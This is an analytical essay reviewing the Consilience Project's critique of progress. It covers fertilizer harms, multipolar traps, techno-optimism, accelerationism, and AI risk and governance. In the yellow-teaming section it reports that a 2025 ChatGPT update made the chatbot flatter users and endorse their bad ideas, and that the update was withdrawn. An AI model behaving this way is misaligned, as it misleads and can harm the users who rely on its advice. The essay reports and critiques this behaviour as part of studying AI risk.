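The team does not total the harms it lists and says a total would be difficult to produce. The European Nitrogen Assessment of 2011 estimated that farm nitrogen causes €20 billion to €150 billion in damage a year in the European Union, and that nitrogen fertilizer brings farmers €10 billion to €100 billion a year in benefits. These ranges overlap too much to show which is larger, but they suggest that it is more useful to ask where extra fertilizer helps than whether Haber-Bosch was good. The first bag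 on a poor field may save a family from hunger, while the last bag on a rich one mostly ends up in the river. The World Bank's *The nitrogen paradox* likewise blames mismanagement for nitrogen's harmful effects in some regions. A country can therefore cut much of the harm without giving up the benefit.

### Land, and people who would not have existed

Defenders of fertilizer say that farming without it would need much more land. If yields fell by a quarter, farmers would need a third more land for the same harvest, and much of it would come from forest. The Consilience Project replies in a note that these defenders assume the same population, and that a world without fertilizer would have had fewer people.

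That answer spares the forest only by assuming there would be fewer people. It may be fair as a remark about history, but it doesn't help a government decide what to do now, because eight billion people are already here. The note adds that the objection misses the point, which is that side effects are complex and often larger than anyone expects. But ploughing more land would be a side effect too. The team had a better reply in its own list, which says that farmers use almost a quarter of the world's cropland solely to grow animal feed. If people ate less meat, they would need less land with or without fertilizer.

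The note also raises the question of whether it is good that those extra billions exist, which the team never addresses. Philosophers disagree. On the total view, a world with more lives worth living is better, other things being equal. On a person-affecting view, an act is good only if it is good for somebody who would have existed anyway, and nobody is worse off for never having been born.

Let *N* be the number of people who would exist with or without fertilizer, *a* their average gain, *M* the number of extra people, *b* the value of each extra life, and *H* the total harm. The net value is *Na* + *kMb* − *H*, and the disagreement is over *k*, which is 1 on the total view and 0 on the person-affecting view. On the total view, if most of those three billion extra lives are worth living, the harms have to be gigantic to outweigh them. On the person-affecting view, the harms matter much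 more to the result, though *Na* is still large because fertilizer also fed people who were already alive and hungry.

The team writes that the hopes of these billions are as valid as anyone else's, but then treats their number mainly as a source of demand for beef and fuel. It also relies heavily on the interests of people not yet born, who will inherit the polluted soil. Someone can consistently hold that we must not harm future people and that we have no reason to create more of them, but that position needs an argument, which the essay doesn't give. The team also asks whether anyone could have known that solving famine would "simply kill us, albeit more slowly," which is a strange description of a century in which average lifespans more than doubled.

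### Why competitors keep dumping

The team blames most of this on perverse incentives, meaning rewards that push people to damage something they value or depend on. For example, a politician who needs votes next year neglects the next decade, and a factory owner who needs profits dumps waste. When rivals face the same reward, they can end up in a multipolar trap, an idea the team takes from Scott Alexander's 2014 blog essay "Meditations on Moloch."

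In a hypothetical case, two firms on the same lake both need clean water. Dumping waste saves a firm 3, but each load costs each firm 2. The table lists firm A's result first and firm B's second.

| | B treats its waste | B dumps |
|---|---|---|
| **A treats its waste** | 0, 0 | −2, +1 |
| **A dumps** | +1, −2 | −1, −1 |

Firm A gains 1 by dumping, whatever firm B does. The same is true for B, so both dump and both lose 1. If only one firm stops, its loss grows from −1 to −2, so neither has a reason to stop alone. A tax of 2 on each load, equal to the damage the load does to the other firm, would make dumping unprofitable for both.

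The team's example is short video. TikTok drew users away from Instagram and YouTube, which then had to offer the same thing, and users' attention spans suffered. This differs from the lake because the harm falls on users rather than on the firms. Suppose the waste in the lake example harmed only a village downstream. Each firm would save 3 by dumping and lose nothing, so the firms would be happy for both to dump. They would have reason to fight a rule that binds everyone, whereas firms caught in a real trap have reason to welcome one.

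Competition explains many external costs, but a monopoly can produce them too. Leaded petrol harmed mostly children, and its seller faced little competition. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey jointly owned the Ethyl Corporation, which held the patents on the lead additive. Alcohol also reduced engine knock, but nobody could patent it.

### Lobbying and slow law

Governments are supposed to correct such incentives. The team argues that they mostly fail, because companies help write the laws, pay for campaigns and hire the officials who used to regulate them. Law also moves more slowly than invention. By the time regulators understood social media, investors had invested billions in it and people had built their livelihoods on it.

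The team's boldest claim is that ordinary Americans have close to zero influence on policy, while laws follow lobbying money and the views of economic elites. The team cites a news report on a 2014 study by political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. Gilens and Page compared nearly 1,800 proposed policy changes with opinion surveys and found that average citizens had almost no independent effect after accounting for the wishes of the affluent and of interest groups. They counted the powerful groups on each side but did not track lobbying money. Later researchers pointed out that the middle class and the rich agree on about nine proposals in ten, so ordinary people often get what they want even if their views do not cause the outcome. When the two disagree, the rich win only slightly more than half the time.

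Lobbying can delay a remedy without preventing it. Technology Networks reports that the journalists of the Forever Pollution Project accuse PFAS makers of running a disinformation campaign against a proposed European ban. The American phase-out of leaded petrol took more than twenty years, and the industry resisted it. Even so, the average lead level in American children's blood fell by about 95% between the late 1970s and the early 2010s, according to a paper the team cites. Elsewhere in the essay, the team grants that the disasters of lead, thalidomide and asbestos would have been far worse without regulation.

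### Removing causes first

The team's remedy begins before anyone invents anything. It asks problem-solvers to take five steps:

1. Name the problem and the need behind it.
2. Ask whether it is really a problem, or a part of life that people would do better to accept.
3. Look for the causes and remove them where possible, especially if people created them.
4. If something remains, look for places where the problem does not arise and copy what works there, or reuse a technology whose effects are already familiar.
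5. Only then consider inventing something new.

PFAS are a strong argument for the third step, since stopping emissions would cut Europe's clean-up bill by a factor of at least thirty. The second step, accepting discomfort, is riskier because the person who decides to accept it may not be the one who feels it. The team's examples are walking instead of driving and grieving without medication, but people also once said that women should accept pain in childbirth.

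Synthetic fertilizer might have passed the method's test, so the method would have done little to prevent the dead zones. Farmers already rotated crops, spread manure and planted clover, whose bacteria take nitrogen from the air. They also imported guano and nitrate from South America. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned that these supplies would run short and that wheat-eating nations would go hungry unless chemists learned to fix nitrogen. Others had therefore worked through the fourth step before Haber and Bosch reached the fifth.

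To address existing harms, the team recommends "synergistic design," which means looking for one change that meets several needs. Its main example is regenerative agriculture. Farmers keep the soil covered, mix and rotate crops, plant trees among them, graze animals in more natural patterns and return compost to the land. Healthier soil holds more water and needs fewer chemicals, so rivers recover and food improves. The team agrees with critics that this does little for the climate, but reasonably replies that a remedy for one problem need not solve another.

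The Consilience Project says almost nothing about how much food regenerative farms produce. Their yields are hard to test because regenerative farming has no fixed set of methods. The team says it may mean less ploughing in one place and deeper ploughing in another. Organic farming is the nearest well-studied comparison, since the team wants to remove synthetic chemicals. Verena Seufert and colleagues found in 2012 that organic yields were on average 25% lower than conventional ones, with gaps from 5% to 34% depending on crop and conditions. A larger review in 2015 by Lauren Ponisio and colleagues put the average gap at about 19%. It also found some support for the team's position, since the gap was less than half that size where organic farmers used mixed planting or good crop rotations.

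These comparisons probably overstate how much food a fully organic world could produce, though. Every harvest removes nitrogen from the field. Compost returns some of it but creates none, and many organic farms use manure from animals that ate conventionally fertilized crops. Pietro Barbieri and colleagues included this nitrogen limit in a 2021 model and found that a completely organic world would produce 36% less food. They also found that 40% to 60% of farmland could convert to organic farming if people kept fewer animals and ate somewhat less. Dennis Keeney, who spent a career studying fertilizers, writes in *100 years of artificial nitrogen* that Haber-Bosch is the one thing he would change in the world, but accepts that there is no going back.

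In 2019 Gotabaya Rajapaksa campaigned for president of Sri Lanka on a promise to move the country to organic farming over ten years. In April 2021, short of foreign currency, his government abruptly banned imports of synthetic fertilizer and pesticides. Farmers had too little compost and no training in managing without chemicals. The government dropped most of the ban within seven months, but the next main rice harvest was more than a third smaller than the one before. A currency crisis and fuel shortages made things worse.

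The disaster is weak evidence about a slow, well-prepared change, and the team never proposed a sudden ban. It does show how dependent farms had become, which supports the team's point that some technologies are hard to withdraw. A managed change can turn out differently. Between 2005 and 2015, a Chinese programme gave about 21 million small farmers advice suited to their own fields, and they used roughly 15% to 18% less nitrogen while harvesting about 11% more grain. But they did it by using synthetic fertilizer better, a less idealistic remedy than the team's.

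### From side effects to collapse

The team's largest claim is that the present course "can only lead to collapse." Side effects grow with the economy, the economy grows exponentially, and the planet is finite, so at some point the damage must break the systems that keep people alive. The team says people can still avoid collapse, but only by changing how they invent.

The argument's weakest assumption is that harm grows as fast as output. Total harm equals output multiplied by harm per unit of output. If output grows by 3% a year and harm per unit falls by 5%, total harm shrinks by about 2% a year. Lead pollution from petrol declined in this way, as did emissions of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Carbon dioxide emissions per dollar of output have also fallen, but total emissions have risen by more than half since 1990. Growth alone doesn't determine whether total harm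 rises or falls, so each harm needs its own forecast.

The team also points to planetary boundaries, nine limits that scientists have proposed for climate, biodiversity, nitrogen and other things. The scientists define each boundary as the edge of a safe zone, beyond which the risk of serious damage increases. A 2023 study found that humanity had crossed six, and a 2025 assessment added a seventh. The team describes the boundaries as points of no return, but people can sometimes return to the safe zone after crossing one.

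Its historical evidence is also thin. The team writes that none of the great civilizations of the past survives and that much of their knowledge was lost with them. But the team concedes in a note that most of them underwent major social transformations and did not rapidly disintegrate. China also survived the fall of Rome. The team is right that a closely connected world has no separate civilization that would survive its collapse, though connection also lets countries send one another grain after a bad harvest.

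A better argument starts from the team's remark that some damage is permanent. People learned from lead because they survived it, but they could not learn in the same way from a nuclear war or an engineered plague that ended civilization. If the chance of such a disaster were half a percent a year, the chance of at least one in a century would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. Nobody knows the true annual figure. This argument does not depend on ordinary pollution growing, and it applies much more to warheads and viruses than to fertilizer or frying pans.

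## The case against techno-optimism and its application to AI

If the gravest danger comes from irreversible mistakes, the Consilience Project most needs to persuade people who want to build powerful technology faster. The team calls their outlook techno-optimism, and says its supporters became more vocal in 2023, when people who believed in the progress narrative or had money in AI companies responded to worries about AI. These optimists disagree with one another more than the team suggests when it treats their positions as versions of the same view.

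### What the optimists wrote

The team defines techno-optimism as the view that technology combined with human passion and ingenuity is the key to a better world. It took this definition from John Danaher, a philosopher of law and technology at the University of Galway. In a 2022 paper, Danaher asked what someone would have to prove to defend this view and considered five objections, including that technological gains cannot be sustained and that people get used to each gain and soon want more. He concluded that nobody can defend the strong forms of techno-optimism, but that a modest form may survive, in which things improve only if people work to improve them. The team does not mention that Danaher had already considered an objection close to its own and conceded a good deal.

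Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI, published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. (The Consilience Project lists it in its notes as "The Techno-Capitalist Manifesto".) Andreessen wrote that more technology can solve any material problem, including those technology created. He listed "sustainability", "tech ethics", "existential risk" and the precautionary principle among the enemy's ideas. He argued that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called those deaths "a form of murder".

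Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is stranger. Its best-known founder is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who wrote under the name Beff Jezos. He argues that physics favours systems that capture and use more energy, so civilization should grow as fast as it can. The movement's early statement of principles expressed no special loyalty to biological life. The movement draws on Nick Land, a British philosopher who in the 1990s described capitalism as a process escaping human control, and who never promised that people would enjoy or survive the result.

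The Consilience Project defines accelerationism as the belief that faster technological progress is inevitable and good on balance, which fits Andreessen well but Land only partly. Its notes also count Nick Bostrom among the philosophers who shaped the accelerationist worldview, though he is best known for a 2014 book warning that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, could wipe out humanity.

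### Solutions that cause new problems

The Consilience Project argues that accelerationists never explain how to stop new solutions from causing worse problems, and that they ignore the growing scale of side effects.

Andreessen's answer to the first complaint is to solve the new problem as well. Whether this works depends on how large each new problem is relative to the last, which nobody can measure. Suppose that solving a problem of size 1 creates another of size *r*, solving that one creates another of size *r*², and so on. The total is 1 + *r* + *r*² + … . If *r* is 0.5, the problems keep shrinking and the total never exceeds 2. If *r* is 1.1, they keep growing, and the tenth new problem is 2.6 times as large as the original.

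Refrigeration shows how hard it is to say which case we are in. Early refrigerators used poisonous gases that sometimes leaked and killed people. Thomas Midgley, the chemist behind leaded petrol, helped to replace them with CFCs, which were harmless to breathe but turned out to destroy the ozone layer. That was a much bigger problem than leaking refrigerators, so *r* was above 1. Chemists then developed HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. This is probably a smaller problem than ozone depletion, which would put *r* below 1 for that step.

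The complaint about scale is stronger, because the optimists' long record of fixing problems is weak evidence about a side effect that would leave no one alive to fix it.

### Hostages and ideologues

The Consilience Project also tries to explain why people who gain little from the present system still believe in progress. It compares them to hostages with Stockholm syndrome, who grow fond of a captor because they depend on him and cannot leave. The standard American manual of psychiatric disorders does not list the syndrome. In a note, the team says it uses the term only "in the loosest sense" and that "trauma bonding" or "codependency" would do as well.

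The evidence is very thin. The team writes that many young people cannot buy a house or afford healthcare as their parents could at the same age, and the supporting note cites a meme from the website iFunny. The claim about houses is partly true, at least in America. But the share of Americans without health insurance roughly halved between 2010 and 2023.

If belief in technology were a hostage's coping mechanism, it should be strongest where people have gained least. A 2024 Ipsos survey found that 83% of Chinese respondents and 80% of Indonesians thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39% of Americans. Living standards in both China and Indonesia have risen enormously within living memory, so their optimism seems to come from ordinary experience. The hostage theory is also nearly impossible to refute, because the team can count any contented believer as either a beneficiary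 or a captive.

Stanford Social Innovation Review's *How to Think about Progress* offers a less insulting explanation, "horizon bias", the tendency to think that whatever we can imagine technology doing is nearly within reach. This seems right about Mars colonies but is less convincing about AI, where predictions that deep learning was about to stall have a terrible record, as Rodriguez and Cox report from an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo.

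Speculating about motives is easy, and the optimists do it too. In *The death of humanity*, a commentary in *Fortune*, Messer (2026) dismissed warnings of human extinction by arguing that everyone telling that story "is selling you something". Some of them are, but that doesn't show that their warnings are wrong.

The team's boldest charge is that immature progress is "the most dangerous ideology in the world". It argues that followers of other ideologies do harm with whatever weapons they have, while the pursuit of immature progress keeps producing stronger weapons and exposes people who don't share the ideology to the results. This is defensible as a claim about what could happen, because a fanatic with an engineered virus is more dangerous than one with a sword, and technological progress makes such a virus possible.

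The Consilience Project also wrongly claims that no ideology besides techno-optimism drives the production of ever more powerful physical technologies or idolizes technology for its constructive power. Lenin defined communism as Soviet power plus the electrification of the whole country. Faith in progress was also not the only motive for building the atomic bomb. The physicists who urged the American government to start work on it feared that Hitler would get one first. Governments fund many weapons out of nationalism and fear, and would continue to do so even if nobody believed in techno-optimism.

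The team is more persuasive when it separates useful from harmful forms of optimism. It defines toxic optimism as refusing to look at costs and toxic pessimism as giving up. A healthy pessimist looks for flaws in a plan to improve it, while a healthy optimist trusts that better plans exist and keeps looking for them. This is sensible advice, but the team will persuade few readers by also describing the optimist as an "empty ghost" with a "gaping void in their soul".

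### Optimists who accept the risk

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, comes close to the team's idea of a healthy optimist. He answered Andreessen in November 2023 in his essay "My techno-optimism". He agreed that delaying most technologies does more harm than good, but made an exception for AI because it might end humanity. He proposed defensive accelerationism, or "d/acc", which means speeding up work on tools that help people protect themselves, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, ahead of tools that help attackers.

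In a January 2025 update, Buterin went further and favoured making users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm. If that proved too weak, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available AI computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. These proposals answer the complaint that optimists have no plan for side effects. But defence is hard to tell from attack, since a program that finds flaws in software helps both the people who fix them and the people who use them to break in.

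Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, began publishing "The Techno-Humanist Manifesto" in instalments in 2024. He judges technology by what it does for human life and counts safety as one result of progress, as in factories and aircraft. He had earlier called his attitude "solutionism", which means admitting that a problem is real and trying to solve it. He probably disagrees with the team most about value, because he puts human beings at the centre and the team criticises the progress narrative for doing so.

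According to Asterisk's *The EA-Progress Studies War Is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue*, people in Crawford's circle tend to refuse to put a probability on doom when there are too many unknowns. The team doesn't give one either, but unlike Crawford's circle, it concludes that ignorance is a reason to wait.

None of these optimists seems to have replied to "Development in Progress" itself. Sympathetic hosts have discussed it, but an informed opponent would have been more useful to the team. In one of these discussions, on Becoming Denizen, Alex Randall said that wise people, unlike merely knowledgeable ones, keep the wider consequences of their choices in mind.

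### AI as an accelerant

In the essay, the Consilience Project describes superintelligence as the optimists' "silver bullet", a machine that will know more than anyone and solve every class of problem. Anyone who believes this has a duty to build it quickly. The Project replies that AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology are "exponential and existential", meaning their power grows at an increasing rate and an accident with them could threaten human survival.

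Daniel Schmachtenberger had worked out much of this a year earlier. *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (Schmachtenberger and Hagens, 2023) combined Hagens's idea of the "superorganism" with Schmachtenberger's idea of the "metacrisis". The superorganism is the world economy, which turns energy and materials into profit without anyone deciding how large it should get. The metacrisis is the set of global dangers that Schmachtenberger thinks share a cause: people have become very good at achieving narrow goals without getting better at choosing good ones.

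On this view, AI's main danger is that it speeds up every other danger. In The Great Simplification's transcript of the interview, Schmachtenberger calls AI "omni use" because people can apply it to nearly every other technology. Unlike a nuclear weapon, AI helps people design drones and drugs, produce propaganda and build the next generation of AI. A company that trains a model to find medicines also makes it easier for somebody else to find poisons.

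He expects efficiency to make the environmental damage worse, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. For example, nobody will spend $110 to mine ore worth $100, but if AI cuts the cost by a fifth, to $88, the mine opens. This can happen, but it doesn't always. If AI reduces the energy needed for some task by 30%, total energy use rises only if people do at least 43% more of it. Sometimes they will, but probably not for heating a house.

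His account of the AI race is stronger. A company that plays down the risks reaches the market first, collects users and money, and can then lobby over the rules. A company that studies the risks carefully may spend its budget learning that it ought not to proceed, and gains no influence from knowing it. He pointed to OpenAI, which began as a non-profit devoted to safety, and to Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI over safety and then found themselves in the same race. (He also called OpenAI a wholly owned subsidiary of Microsoft, which it never was.)

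Schmachtenberger concluded that nobody can safely build ever more general AI under capitalism and national rivalry. To do so safely, the builders would have to aim for all life to thrive forever. No such group exists, and he offered no way to recognize one, so in practice his standard amounts to a ban. He also feared that a central power strong enough to stop everyone could become a tyranny. He wanted a third option, a new form of collective decision-making wiser than markets or present-day democracy, but he only outlined it.

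Hagens is less sure that AI will get that far. When he introduced another conversation with Schmachtenberger (The Great Simplification, 2024), he said he expected energy and other limits to constrain it first, though he deferred to his guest. By early 2026, he was describing AI as the superorganism "building its own cognitive layer" (The Great Simplification, *A Country of Geniuses*, 2026).

### Yellow teaming a chatbot

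The Consilience Project uses yellow teaming to foresee such effects. In red teaming, which began in the military, people attack a plan or product to find out how it fails. A yellow team assumes that the product works and asks what else it will do. The project stresses "affordances", the things a tool makes possible whether or not its designers intended them. Twitter's designers built it for short public messages, but it also gave propagandists a cheap way to amplify a story with automated accounts.

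Four of the team's questions, put to OpenAI's ChatGPT, show what the method can find.

*What must its makers extract from the biosphere?* They need mostly electricity, along with water and metals. In mid-2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours, and the company reported about 2.5 billion prompts a day. At those rates, queries would use 0.31 terawatt-hours a year, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes. The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to "AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds" (Enlit World, April 2026), so chat queries would account for less than a thousandth of the total. This estimate excludes training, and long agent tasks use far more than a short chat. Judging products one at a time is also a weakness of the method, because each can look harmless while the industry's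 demand doubles. The International Energy Agency expects data centres to use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, according to "IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030" (Asianet Newsable, November 2026).

*What do users get more or less of?* One thing they get more of is company. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it.

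*Does it give some people much more power than others?* In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their bad ideas. Some testers had felt that something was off, but the company released it because the measurements and user trials looked good, then withdrew it within days. A few employees had changed how ChatGPT advised hundreds of millions of people. A yellow team might well have caught the problem, if it had been allowed to overrule the test results.

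*How will competitors respond?* Google's managers declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in 2022 and announced a rival chatbot the following February. OpenAI could have predicted this response, but it's much less clear what it should have done about it.

Since 2024 the name "yellow teaming" has been adopted mainly in training for software developers. PyTorch's *Yellow Teaming on Arm* (2025) describes a Berlin workshop, run by the chip designer Arm, where participants built an AI assistant to help them look for hidden consequences. Arm has also tried the method on an imaginary app that turns a group chat into a pop song. The Linux Foundation has a short course called *Building Responsible AI with Yellow Teaming*.

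PyTorch's *Build Responsible AI Products with your own Yellow Teaming LLM* recommends yellow teaming partly because it helps companies "stand out in a crowded market". Arm's developer project *Responsible AI and Yellow Teaming* (2025) asks for a detailed account of unintended consequences and also aims to promote AI development on Arm's chips. There is nothing wrong with these commercial aims, but such uses test yellow teaming where its findings are easy to act on, and a team needs it to work when the findings mean the product should be cancelled.

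### Proof before release

For the most dangerous technologies, the team wants developers to prove safety first and does not rely on volunteers. It bases this on the precautionary principle, which it takes to mean that when effects are uncertain and the harm could be severe or irreversible, precautions should come before deployment.

The rule worked in the case of thalidomide, which the Consilience Project names as a disaster of naive progress. The United States largely escaped that disaster because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence and never approved the drug.

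Safety is harder to prove for AI. If a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Aircraft designers must show that a catastrophic failure is expected less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, so they calculate the rate from the known failure rates of parts they understand. Nobody understands the inside of a large AI model well enough to do the same, and random trials don't represent malicious users, who look for ways to make the system fail. The Consilience Project recognizes part of this problem when it asks regulators to consider how "understandable" a technology is. Applied strictly, its rule would keep every frontier model off the market for now.

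American lawmakers have moved some way towards the team's demand. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, according to "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026). The bill comes closest of the current proposals, but it is not law. Approval might also come too late, since a company can use a powerful model internally long before releasing it.

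State laws require much less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027 with a 72-hour reporting deadline (The Paypers, "New York RAISE Act", November 2026). Illinois will require independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI", July 2026). These laws let the public see what developers are doing but do not require developers to prove anything before release.

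Still, the team's remark that there was "little meaningful opposition" to relentless technological progress quickly became outdated. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, described the alarm after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the leading companies of acting irresponsibly. Merchant does not believe AI will exterminate humanity, but thinks the fear of it may strengthen a movement against technology companies.

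### Whether careful companies can survive

The team's own theory of the multipolar trap implies that voluntary caution should fail. Anthropic has now provided a partial test of that prediction. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (November 2026), announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a model's aims match what people intend). So a leading company can exercise some restraint, though the effect may be small. The AI Futures Project (December 2026) estimated in "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'" that the pause would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

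Schmachtenberger said in 2023 that the way out of such a trap is agreement, and the companies have begun to discuss one. The Next Web reported in "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get" (November 2026) that Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman had proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers could pass these limits only after showing adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Anthropic objected in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (December 2026) that this measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, as proxy measures usually are.

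Agreement between companies also carries a legal risk. Chatbot subscribers have already sued four companies, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown was an illegal deal between competitors (Associated Press, "Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown", September 2026). A law that bound everyone would avoid this problem. Without such a law, yellow teaming will probably survive where it costs little or helps sell the product.

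The optimists have a serious point that any such law would also do harm. Schmachtenberger made this point better than Andreessen did when he said that if his daughter were dying of cancer, he would not want to hear about slowing down the systems that might save her. Precaution can cause deaths that never appear in a risk assessment. When Germany began closing its nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident, power stations burned more coal, and economists later estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

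As a rough calculation, suppose that AI would save 100,000 lives a year through better medicine, so that a year's delay would lose those lives. If the danger is the death of all eight billion people, the delay is worthwhile once it lowers the chance of that by more than 1 in 80,000, even if future generations count for nothing. A ten-year slowdown, such as the one Rodriguez and Cox describe in Kokotajlo's proposal "AI 2040: Plan A", would need to lower it by 1 in 8,000 if AI would save 100,000 lives a year, or by 1 in 800 if it would save a million. Anyone who takes extinction from AI seriously will find these thresholds low. But the delay won't lower the risk if a less careful developer uses the time to catch up. An app that writes pop songs poses no such risk, so the same reasoning doesn't support making its developers wait.

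Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, thinks most of the loss is avoidable. He argued in The Great Simplification (2026) that narrow systems could cure particular diseases and bring the economic benefits without anyone building a general superintelligence. If he is right, that would be the best answer to the father of the sick child. But the leading companies now use the same general models for biology, mathematics and programming, and they would have to be persuaded or forced to build something else.
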